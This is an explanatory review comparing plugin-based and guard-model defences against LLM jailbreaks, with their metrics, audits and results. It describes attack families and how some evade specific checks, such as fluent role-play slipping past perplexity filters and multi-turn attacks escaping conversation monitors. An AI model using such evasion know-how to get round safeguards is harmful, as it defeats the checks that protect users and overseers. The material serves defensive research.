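# Comparing plugin-based and guard-model defences against LLM jailbreaks on a common benchmark

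## Jailbreaks, external defences and the parts of a comparison

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model to give an answer its developer trained it not to give. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text that include material on weapons, fraud and malicious software. Before releasing a model, developers use safety training to keep it from sharing this material. Many also add separate checks around the trained model, such as a filter on its input and a classifier on its output. Researchers compare these checks by testing them with jailbreaks and counting how many succeed.

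Safety training takes several forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also lists training on principles and feedback that a model has written, and automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that trigger unsafe behaviour. Models trained in these ways commonly meet harmful requests with a stock refusal. OpenAI has partly moved away from that. Older training taught the model to refuse based on the apparent intent of the question. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method, which OpenAI applied to GPT-5, that rewards answers, including partial ones, for being safe and useful.

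Models can remain vulnerable to jailbreaks after safety training. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) attribute this to a tension between training models to be helpful and training them to be harmless, and note that more capable models are also better at following malicious instructions. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of jailbreak defences, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier work to add that safety training can fail on inputs unlike those used in it.

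Benchmarks sort attacks into families, mostly by how the prompt is produced. Hand-written jailbreaks, such as the role-play prompts users share online, exploit a model's tendency to accept the framing it is given. Optimised strings come from a search program that keeps adjusting text, often into gibberish, until the model becomes more likely to comply. In model-written attacks, a second language model drafts the prompt and can revise it based on the replies. Disguised or translated attacks hide the purpose of a request or put the request in a language that safety training barely covered. Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation so that no single message looks alarming.

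These families are a convenience, and different papers list different ones. *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a defence of the same name, treats translated attacks as a separate family and has no multi-turn family. The 2025 survey, which has the same first author, groups translation under disguise and adds multi-turn attacks. Luo and Han deliberately exclude multi-turn attacks. An average "over all attack families" therefore depends on which list is used.

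A formal definition helps with what follows. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, another survey in the genre, start from a harmful prompt $P_{harm}$ that the model would normally refuse. This is the base request. The attacker applies a transformation $T$ to get the jailbreak prompt, and the model returns a response:

$$P_j = T(P_{harm}), \qquad R = M(P_j)$$

The jailbreak succeeds if $\mathrm{Judge}(R, P_{harm})$ is true, meaning that a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides that the response fulfils the intent of the base request. The judge does not receive the transformed prompt $P_j$, because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. For example, if an attack wraps a request in a story and the model writes a story with nothing usable in it, the attack has failed even though the response answers $P_j$ well.

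### Plugin-based and model-based defences

Because single safeguards fail, developers stack them, a practice that the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. The SelfDefend paper divides defences into plugin-based and model-based. Plugin-based defences, such as a filter that rejects odd-looking prompts, attach to an existing model without changing it. Model-based defences change the target model (the one being protected), usually through further training, such as fine-tuning it on attack prompts until it resists them. Guard models are separate models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. They count as plugin-based, even though they are trained themselves, because they leave the target model unchanged.

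The practical difference between external and model-based defences is the access they need. Someone who uses a closed model through an interface can send and receive text but cannot see or change the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Xu and colleagues call this person a black-box defender, who can only filter or modify the input before the model runs and filter or adjust the output afterwards. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking in AI agents, states that model-based methods usually require access to the model, extra safety data, and training or editing.

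Customers can partly get around this limit by paying the vendor for fine-tuning, but OpenAI is phasing out that option. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never run fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Because other vendors may keep selling the service, we can say only that customers of closed models are usually limited to adding plugin-based defences.

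Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the SelfDefend paper that the line between the two kinds is blurry. They compare twenty defences, eleven plugin-based and nine model-based. Being plugin-based overlaps heavily with working with closed models, but the two properties are not the same. By their assessment, eight of the eleven plugin-based defences work with closed models. The other three need access to the target model's internals; GradSafe, for instance, compares gradients (measures of how the model's output responds to changes in its weights). None of the nine model-based defences works fully with closed models, though one that relies on hand-written instructions works partly.

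Most plugin-based defences add delay because they run an extra step on every prompt, while most model-based defences add none after training. However, the developer has to repeat that training for every new model, but can reuse a filter from one model to the next.

### One prompt, from sender to verdict

In a system with both kinds of check around the target model, the input filter processes each prompt first and allows it, blocks it or, in some designs, rewrites it. If the filter blocks the prompt, the user gets a canned message such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that", and the target model never runs.

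If the filter allows the prompt, the target model answers, or refuses because of its safety training. The output classifier then reads the response, often together with the prompt, and either passes it to the user or replaces it with the canned message. The order varies in real systems. SelfDefend, for example, runs its check alongside the target model and holds the answer back until the check clears. In systems that fetch documents or call tools, an input filter doesn't check text that comes in after the user's message.

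The judge is separate from this system. The experimenters run it afterwards to score the system's output. It is easy to confuse with an output classifier because both may be language models that check the same response for harm, but only the classifier's decision affects what the user sees.

An attack on the defended system therefore has to meet a joint condition. With $P$ for the attack prompt, $R$ for the response and $G$ for the harmful goal in the base request:

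$$\text{success} = [\text{the defence allows the exchange}] \;\wedge\; [\mathrm{Judge}(R, G) = \text{true}]$$

An input filter allows the exchange if it allows $P$, and an output classifier does so if it allows $R$. When both are in place, both must allow it. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier evaluations attacked bare models, so they tested only the second half of the condition and may have overstated how well jailbreaks work in practice. One of the paper's ten attacks succeeded on 99% of requests against Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, when it had no external defences. But Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, flagged 100% of that attack's prompts at the input.

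That is good evidence that a prompt can be very effective against a model and still be easy for a filter to detect. It is weaker evidence that the filter would hold up against attacks designed to evade it, because jailbreak attacks of this kind typically target the model's own alignment and don't try to evade a filter. Some of the more advanced attacks in the same study did evade detection, but lost some of their overall effectiveness in doing so. An attacker has to get past both the model's alignment and the filter, and changes that help with one can make the other harder.

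### What goes into a comparison

Any comparison of defences has six parts: base requests, attacks, a target model, a defence, a judge and a set of harmless prompts. In their 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues used nine attacks. Six started from 100 base requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and the other three used ready-made prompts from other collections. The targets were two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B. They tested nine defences, some in more than one version. GPT-4o judged each response on a scale from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The harmless prompts were 805 everyday instructions and 1,000 that look toxic but aren't.

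Other teams use different prompts, attacks and judges. Xin and colleagues merged several collections into 417 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, has 510 harmful behaviours and 18 attack methods, according to *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026). Judges vary the most. For most attacks, the SelfDefend paper checks answers against a list of refusal phrases and counts any answer containing none of them as a successful attack. A model trained in OpenAI's newer style could therefore be counted as jailbroken for giving a harmless partial answer that uses none of those phrases.

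The comparison includes harmless prompts because a defence that blocks everything stops every attack, and the attack results alone would not show that it also blocks harmless requests.

### The rates

These parts give four rates. The invented counts below describe an input filter tested on 100 attack prompts, one per base request and each sent once, and 200 harmless prompts.

| | Defence blocks | Defence allows, judge finds no harm | Defence allows, judge finds harm | Total |
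|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | 70 | 18 | 12 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 10 | 190 | 0 | 200 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of base requests for which the whole system, defence included, gives a response that the judge finds harmful. Here it is 12/100, or 12%. The bypass rate is the share of attacks that the defence lets through, whatever the target model then does. Here it is (18 + 12)/100, or 30%. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful items that a classifier flags. Every attack prompt carries a harmful request, so this filter's rate is 70/100, or 70%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, here 10/200, or 5%. Many classifiers output a score and block anything above a threshold that the operator sets. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless prompts, so neither of the last two rates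 is very informative without the other.

ASR and bypass rate are tied together by the joint condition:

$$\text{ASR} = \text{bypass rate} \times \text{share of allowed attacks that end in a harmful response}$$

With the counts above, 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. The defence controls the first factor. The second depends largely on the target model and the judge, and it can be the main reason the ASR is low. When Wang and colleagues sent harmful requests in Bengali to Llama-3-8B-Instruct behind Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, the classifier let all of them through. The ASR was 4.4%, the same as with no defence. Someone who saw only that figure might think Prompt Guard was an excellent defence against translated attacks.

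A filter can also block many attacks without lowering the ASR much. In the same study, Llama Guard, used as an input filter, blocked about 30% of attacks on average across the nine kinds, but the average ASR fell only from 23.7% to 22.7%. The target model would apparently have refused most of the blocked attacks anyway.

Papers use the names of these rates inconsistently. The survey calls its bypass rate the "pass guardrail rate". For output classifiers, this rate counts only the harmful responses that the classifier misses, not the refusals it correctly lets through, so it equals the ASR. As a result, Llama Guard's ASR is almost the same at the input (22.7%) and the output (22.5%), but its pass guardrail rate falls from 70.4% to 22.5%, which wrongly suggests a threefold improvement. Xin and colleagues report an ASR that ignores the filters, and "FP" in their formula for the pass rate stands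 for harmful items that the filter missed, which are usually called false negatives.

Even when two papers define ASR the same way, the defence with the lower ASR is not necessarily better. In the SelfDefend paper, one attack with optimised strings succeeded against GPT-3.5 on 56% of requests without a defence and on 19% with the better of two versions of SelfDefend. The same attack succeeded on only 8% of requests against GPT-4 without a defence, because the target model was different. ASR can also be lower because the judge counts fewer responses as successful attacks, the attacker gets fewer attempts per request, or the prompts are easier to defend against. These differences are harder to spot in a table of results.

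## Filters that measure or alter the prompt

Researchers designed the first wave of jailbreak filters in 2023 and early 2024, largely in response to optimised strings. These filters measure how unusual a prompt's text is, or alter the prompt to disrupt the attack. Each relies on a property of optimised strings that a fluent, hand-written jailbreak may lack.

### Perplexity filtering

A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises how well those predictions match the actual text. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to token $x_i$ after reading the tokens before it:

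$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Suppose a prompt has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −4.16 and average −1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or 2.83. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. If each token had a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be 1,000.

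A perplexity filter uses a reference model to measure how improbable a prompt's tokens are, and blocks the prompt if its perplexity is above a threshold. Optimised strings are often gibberish, so their perplexity is very high, while a role-play scenario written by a person is ordinary prose and gets an ordinary score.

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) tested the idea with GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model. They generated about 1,400 attack prompts containing optimised strings, and nearly 90% of them had a perplexity above 1,000. The best threshold for detecting attacks was also close to 1,000. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially very short ones and those containing code, mathematics or languages other than English.

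Prompt length helps to separate the two groups because an optimised string is added to a complete request, which makes the prompt long. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length. It raised the F2 score, which penalises missed attacks more than false alarms, from 87.2% to 94.2%. In the test set, it caught 355 of 359 optimised strings but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

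In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) instead set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in AdvBench, a public collection. Every plain request therefore passed, which shows that the filter detects strange text rather than harmful intent. When the researchers added optimised strings, at most 1% of the prompts got through on any of five target models. The filter also flagged about 6% of everyday instructions on average.

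A long ordinary passage can hide a short strange one. If the four tokens in the first example come before four tokens with a probability of 0.001 each, the perplexity of all eight is only 53. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which splits the prompt into stretches of ten tokens and blocks it if any stretch scores too high. It flagged about 9% of everyday instructions on average and 16% with one of the models. They considered dropping one harmless prompt in ten untenable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence instead of rejecting them. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* extends the windowed idea by looking for suspicious tokens one at a time.

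Perplexities from different language models are not comparable, as *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out, so a threshold from one paper can't simply be reused with another reference model. But the weakness against fluent text seems to be general. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers the related problem of hostile instructions inside an email the model retrieves, and there too a perplexity filter worked extremely well against unreadable attack text and poorly against readable text.

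### SmoothLLM

Optimised strings are also fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly changing a tenth of the characters in such a string could bring its ASR below 1%. Their defence, also called SmoothLLM, makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each. It changes characters throughout the prompt because the location of any optimised string is unknown.

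The target model then answers every copy, and an internal checker labels each response as jailbroken or not. SmoothLLM returns a random response from those with the majority label. It alters the input but bases its decision on the output. It needs only text access, so it works with closed models.

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one altered copy does not jailbreak the target model. With $N$ copies, the defence fails only if more than half of them produce a jailbroken response, so a tie counts as a success. The probability that it succeeds is:

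$$\Pr(\text{defended}) = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, voting raises the chance of stopping the attack to 99.4% when the alteration is good ($\alpha = 0.8$), but lowers it to 3.3% when the alteration is poor ($\alpha = 0.2$).

A high $\alpha$ is good for the defender. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of six defences, calls $\alpha$ the "escape probability" in one passage and the "disruption probability" in another. The second name is correct, because the paper's formula is the same as the original.

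To work out $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack is "k-unstable", which means it fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of the optimised string have changed. A typical prompt in their experiments had 168 characters, 95 of them in the string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, on average about nine of them in the string. If five changes are enough to break the attack, almost every copy will break it. If the attack still works after 16 changes, $\alpha$ is zero and extra copies don't help.

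In the SmoothLLM experiments, optimised strings succeeded on 98% of requests against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2, two open-weight models. With more than six copies of the prompt and enough altered characters, SmoothLLM brought both figures below 1%. Even two copies, with 10% of the characters replaced, reduced the ASR to about 14% and 3%. The theory does not cover model-written attacks, which are fluent, but the defence still halved their ASR on Vicuna and GPT-4. Across four target models, it reduced their ASR by 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter.

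This defence runs the target model once for each altered copy of the prompt, and it makes answers to ordinary questions worse. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, with 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Heavy alteration can also distort the measured ASR. Robey and colleagues found that a model given a badly garbled prompt often replies that the question is a series of unrelated words, and several judges count that reply as a successful jailbreak.

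### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a defence designed to give a guarantee that also covers optimised strings nobody has found yet. It uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions as harmful, the defence blocks the prompt.

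If an attacker has added a string of at most $d$ tokens to the end of a base request, one of the shortened versions is exactly the base request. The defence is then certain to block the prompt if the filter recognises the base request on its own. Write $P$ for a harmful request, $s$ for the added string, and 1 for "flagged" and 0 for "not flagged". The guarantee, averaged over a set of harmful requests, is:

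$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\text{erase-and-check}(P+s)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P}[\text{filter}(P)] \quad \text{for every } s \text{ with } |s| \le d$$

The filter's true-positive rate on plain harmful requests is therefore a minimum for the whole defence's rate, and researchers can measure it without running any attacks. It was 92% on 520 AdvBench requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task.

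Checking shortened versions of a prompt makes a large difference when the attacker targets the filter itself. Kumar and colleagues optimised 20-token strings to get harmful prompts past their DistilBERT filter. When the filter checked only the full prompt, it labelled all of these prompts as safe. When it also checked a random 30% of the shortened versions, it caught more than 90% of them. This faster variant has no guarantee, because it may skip the version with the adversarial string removed.

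The guarantee holds only if the hostile text is short and at the end of the prompt. A role-play jailbreak usually meets neither condition, since cutting its last 20 tokens leaves most of the role-play intact. Kumar and colleagues extended the method to strings in the middle of the prompt and to hostile tokens scattered through it, but the number of versions to check grows quickly, and even DistilBERT took 28 seconds per prompt for up to six scattered tokens.

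Each extra check also adds a chance of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake. This was rare in the basic version, where about 97% of harmless prompts passed with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. But ChatGPT wrote those prompts for the study, and real users' prompts may be more varied.

### Rewriting, masking and gradients

Random typos damage harmless prompts too, so later methods alter the text more gently. Jain and colleagues had already tried using a language model to paraphrase each prompt once. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) combined rewriting with SmoothLLM's vote. Their defence uses seven kinds of rewrite, including spelling correction, summarising and translation.

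Different rewrites work against different attacks. Correcting the spelling changes much of an optimised string but little of a fluent prompt, while a summary may drop the fictional frame around a harmful request. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the rewrites for each prompt. They report that this protects against both optimised strings and fluent attacks better than earlier defences did. The method needs no access to the target model's weights, but it assumes that a rewrite can preserve the meaning of a harmless prompt and still remove whatever makes an attack work.

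Self-denoising hides random words, asks the target model to fill the gaps, and takes a vote over several restored versions. It doesn't need access to the model's weights, but it relies on the model restoring the ordinary meaning and leaving out the attack. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) introduced the method with a formal guarantee for classification tasks. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) applied it to jailbreaks, where the evidence for it is experimental.

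Most smoothing defences use a second language model to rewrite prompts or check responses. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) notes that this adds a lot of computation and that the second model may also need defending.

The gradient-based detectors GradSafe and Gradient Cuff need access to the target model's internals, so neither works with closed models. GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant reply and computes how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. It then compares the result with the pattern that known harmful prompts produce. Gradient Cuff adds slight noise to the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, and estimates how sharply the model's tendency to refuse changes.

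### An audit with fluent prompts

Pratap and colleagues tested such defences against fluent attacks. They ran six defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and collected 13,800 records. The 100 single-turn prompts, mostly from more than 40 public sources, used devices such as role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defence assumes and what they expected to see if the prompts violated that assumption.

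The six defences were SmoothLLM, erase-and-check, self-denoising, semantic smoothing, a perplexity filter and a sequential monitor, which checks the whole conversation after each turn. Pratap and colleagues tested the monitor on separate four-turn attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions, so the last column of the table is not comparable with the others. All figures are attack success rates (ASRs) in per cent.

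| Target model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoising | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter | Monitor, four-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 75.7 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 | 56.1 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 | 59.9 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
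| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.9 |
| Average | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 16.0 | 11.5 | 42.1 |

No defence changed the single-turn average by more than about three percentage points. That average understates what a defence can do, because four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without one. Only Phi-4 and Granite had room to improve, so only their single-turn results can show whether these defences help.

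According to the audit, a defence can make a model less safe. Phi-4's ASR rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random characters disturb the surface wording that Phi-4 had learned to refuse. Voting could also contribute, because a prompt that succeeds on 70% of tries will succeed on a majority of ten copies about 85% of the time.

The evidence for a real increase is weak, though. The p-value is about 0.03, and the researchers did not adjust for making 30 such comparisons, which could produce about one result that strong by chance. The runs also seem to have differed for reasons unrelated to the defences. In their original designs, erase-and-check and perplexity filters only block prompts, so they can lower an ASR but not raise it. Yet in the same table, DeepSeek's ASR rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check, and Gemma's rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity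 filter.

The audit's statistical test gives a p-value below 0.001 for the difference between 0 and 11 successes out of 100, which is much stronger evidence of a difference than the result for Phi-4. The cause could be random variation in the models' answers, errors by the judge or differences in how the researchers ran the tests. The judge was a guard model, Llama Guard 3, and its mistakes affect every result.

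Self-denoising produced the largest single-turn change. It halved Granite's ASR from 56% to 28% (p < 0.001), but Phi-4's rose from 24% to 36%. Pratap and colleagues attribute the increase to how a model fills the gaps in a role-play prompt, where the most natural completion is the role-play. Semantic smoothing has a similar problem, since a faithful rewrite of a harmful request is still harmful. On both vulnerable models, ASR was higher with semantic smoothing than with no defence.

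For erase-and-check, the researchers removed up to 10%, 30% and 50% of each prompt, with an average of 198 tokens removed at the 50% setting. The average ASR was 13.16% at all three settings. Deeper erasure gives the filter more versions to check, so the unchanged ASR means that the extra versions exposed nothing new. This fits the theory, because no shortened version of a role-play is a clean base request.

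The audit lists 91 successful jailbreaks among prompts for which the filter had flagged every version. This is hard to reconcile with the original method that Kumar and colleagues describe, which blocks a prompt if even one version is flagged. The result is therefore better evidence about where the hostile content sits than about the ASR of the defence as designed.

The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. Those records reuse the same 100 prompts across six models and five thresholds, so they provide much less independent evidence than 3,000 separate prompts would. The result was also predictable, because Pratap and colleagues define the attacks they study as fluent prompts with ordinary perplexity and no short section whose removal would make them harmless. That definition excludes the attacks that perplexity filters and erase-and-check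 were built to stop. Alon and Kamfonas had already reported that their classifier missed every human-written jailbreak. The audit's new findings are that such prompts are easy to find in public and that some of them work on recent models.

### The conversation monitor

The monitor is a fairer test, because its developers designed it for attacks spread over several turns. In the audit's version, a scorer gives each turn $i$ a number $\ell_i$, which is positive if the turn looks more like part of an attack than like harmless conversation. The monitor keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

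$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1} + \ell_i), \qquad G_0 = 0$$

The monitor raises an alarm when the running total of the turn scores, which cannot fall below zero, reaches a threshold. If four turns score −0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, the totals are 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.2, so a monitor with a threshold of 3 raises no alarm. The method assumes that scores tend to be positive once an attack has begun, but an attack made of polite, harmless-looking questions may never produce such scores.

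Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor raised no alarm in 87.9% of those. Its developers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark. The two figures describe slightly different systems, because the original paper did not specify how to add up evidence across turns and Pratap and colleagues chose to use a running total. They also pooled results from a keyword scorer and a language-model scorer, which may fail in different ways.

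The monitor also raised 523 alarms in conversations that did not end in a jailbreak, which the audit counts as false positives. But these conversations appear to be failed attacks, and the audit would count an alarm as false even if it had stopped an attack in time. The claim that this version gives more false alarms than correct ones is therefore doubtful. The conclusion that it misses most attacks still holds, because even if all 523 alarms had stopped attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the monitor would have caught only 829 of 3,049, or 27%.

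### Choice of model and choice of defence

Pratap and colleagues conclude that, for a given kind of attack, choosing a better model matters more than choosing a better defence. In the single-turn tests, four models had an ASR of 0% with no defence, while the lowest ASR with any defence was 11% for Phi-4 and 28% for Granite. These results support the conclusion for the six models and the defences tested. The audit left out output classifiers and did not compare how often the single-turn defences block harmless prompts, so it can't show that external defences in general matter less.

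The prompts were also non-adaptive, meaning that nobody wrote them to get past a particular defence. The failures are therefore stronger evidence against the defences, which failed even against attacks that weren't aimed at them. Self-denoising improved Granite, but that improvement might not hold against an attacker who knew about the defence.

Models that resisted single-turn attacks did not always resist four-turn attacks. DeepSeek and OLMo both refused every single-turn prompt, but four-turn attacks succeeded 75.7% of the time on DeepSeek, the highest rate of the six models, and 5% of the time on OLMo. The audit has no four-turn results without the monitor, but the monitor only halts conversations, so it can't have caused the attacks to succeed.

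## Guard models that classify prompts and responses

Guard models classify text by its meaning, under a policy their developer wrote. Perplexity filters and defences that use altered copies of a prompt respond to its form, so they tend to miss harmful requests in ordinary prose.

### Building a guard model

*AprielGuard* (2025) describes how ServiceNow, a software company, built a guard model of the same name. The developers first listed the harms to flag, using 16 categories from an existing dataset. They wrote a second list for types of attack, because a prompt can be harmful without being an attack, and vice versa. For example, a plain request for bomb-making instructions is harmful but isn't an attack, while a message telling the model to ignore its instructions and just say hello is an attack with a harmless purpose.

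The next step is to collect labelled examples. ServiceNow generated all of its training text with language models, including some without safety training. It then removed near-duplicates and added typos and paraphrases so that the guard would depend less on exact wording. The finished set had about 328,000 examples, 40% of them unsafe.

Some developers also pair each harmful example with a harmless one on the same subject, so that the guard doesn't learn to flag the subject itself. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) did this for a small Russian and English guard, pairing, for instance, harmful examples about drugs with harmless ones about pharmacology.

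The developers then fine-tune an existing model on these examples until it predicts the labels. Many guards give their answer as the next token, in the same way that a chatbot produces a word. If the model assigns a score $z_u$ to "unsafe" and $z_s$ to "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_s}}$$

With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the probability is 0.69. HiveTraceGuard-Pro picks whichever label has the higher score, which is the same as a threshold of 0.5, so it would flag this text. An operator who set the threshold at 0.7 would let it through.

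### Small classifiers, generative guards and guards that reason

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier with 86 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the guards described below. It labels prompts as benign or malicious, and Meta designed it to detect attack techniques. That may be why an earlier version let through every plain harmful request in Bengali, since a translated request need not contain any of those techniques. It also processes only 512 tokens at a time. To test it on longer prompts, ServiceNow split them into overlapping pieces and used the highest score.

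Generative guards are larger language models that write out a label. Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known family. Versions 1 to 3 have 7 or 8 billion parameters and build on successive Llama models, while version 4 has 12 billion and also reads images. WildGuard classifies whether a request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Google's ShieldGemma covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. A response that helps with fraud may fall outside all four categories, so a benchmark that labels it harmful could count a miss even when ShieldGemma has applied its own policy correctly.

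Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, has a third label, "controversial", for borderline text. The same model can run in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or loose mode, which treats it as safe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard goes further by applying a policy that the user writes. It has no default policy, so ServiceNow used its own for its tests.

GuardReasoner writes an explanation before it gives its labels. The explanations used to train such guards often come from a larger model that receives the prompt and its correct label and has to justify the label. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, object that this teaches a guard to argue for only one side. Their guard, ARBITER, writes the strongest arguments for a harmless reading of the prompt and for a harmful one, then compares them.

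Writing out reasoning slows a guard model down. In *REALGUARD*'s tests (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), GuardReasoner-8B wrote about 269 tokens of reasoning per decision and took 792 milliseconds, compared with 29 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3-8B.

### Checking the prompt and checking the response

A guard model that classifies prompts has to predict harm before the target model has answered, and many jailbreaks make this harder by disguising the request. Guards can also check the target model's response. A response usually has to contain the harmful information to be useful to the attacker, so even a disguised request can lead to an answer that is easy to recognise as harmful.

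A guard that classifies responses has to tell harmful answers apart from refusals and warnings, which often mention the same subject. An attacker can also get the target model to answer in code words or riddles, which may look harmless to a guard that reads the response without the prompt.

The guards that Liu and colleagues tested mostly caught a smaller share of harmful responses than of harmful requests. WildGuard's true-positive rate averaged 90.5% for requests and 72.3% for responses, while Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode averaged 94.9% and 83.0%. The requests and responses came partly from different datasets, which could explain some of the drop. But Llama Guard 3 and 4, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and GuardReasoner also scored lower on responses on the two benchmarks that supplied both, HarmBench and WildGuard's own test set.

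A guard's score on responses also depends on how the tester presents them. Oblakov and colleagues gave every guard in their comparison the response on its own, as if a user had written it. Their response scores therefore measure how well the guards classify a response without its prompt, which may differ from how well they perform in a real conversation.

### Constitutional Classifiers

A guard that checks only complete responses makes the user wait until the whole response is written. A streaming check avoids this by scoring the response while the target model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, which Anthropic built mainly to stop chatbots from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

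The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, while helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. A language model without safety training writes prompts and responses for each category. Anthropic then translates and paraphrases them, adds known jailbreak styles, and trains an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. If a new threat appears, it can edit the list and generate new training data.

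After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished response will be harmful. If any estimate exceeds the threshold, the system stops the response. With $t_{1:j}$ for the first $j$ tokens and $y = 1$ for a harmful response, the score that matters after $k$ tokens is the highest so far:

$$m_k = \max_{j \le k}\; p(y = 1 \mid t_{1:j})$$

Suppose the estimates for four tokens are 0.05, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.6. The system stops at the third token, so the user never sees the fourth, even though the estimate would have fallen back below the threshold there. A single mistakenly high estimate can therefore cut off a harmless answer.

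Anthropic tested two versions. For the first, it invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten questions about weapons, offering rewards of up to $15,000. Anthropic estimated that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. No submission answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. One submission had appeared to do so, but a fault in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised an alarm.

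This first version also refused far more harmless requests than later ones. The second version, with smaller classifiers, increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. In automated tests, the protected model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The 3,000 hours of human testing were on the first version and the low refusal figure is from the second, so these results don't show that one system can both withstand human attackers and add few refusals.

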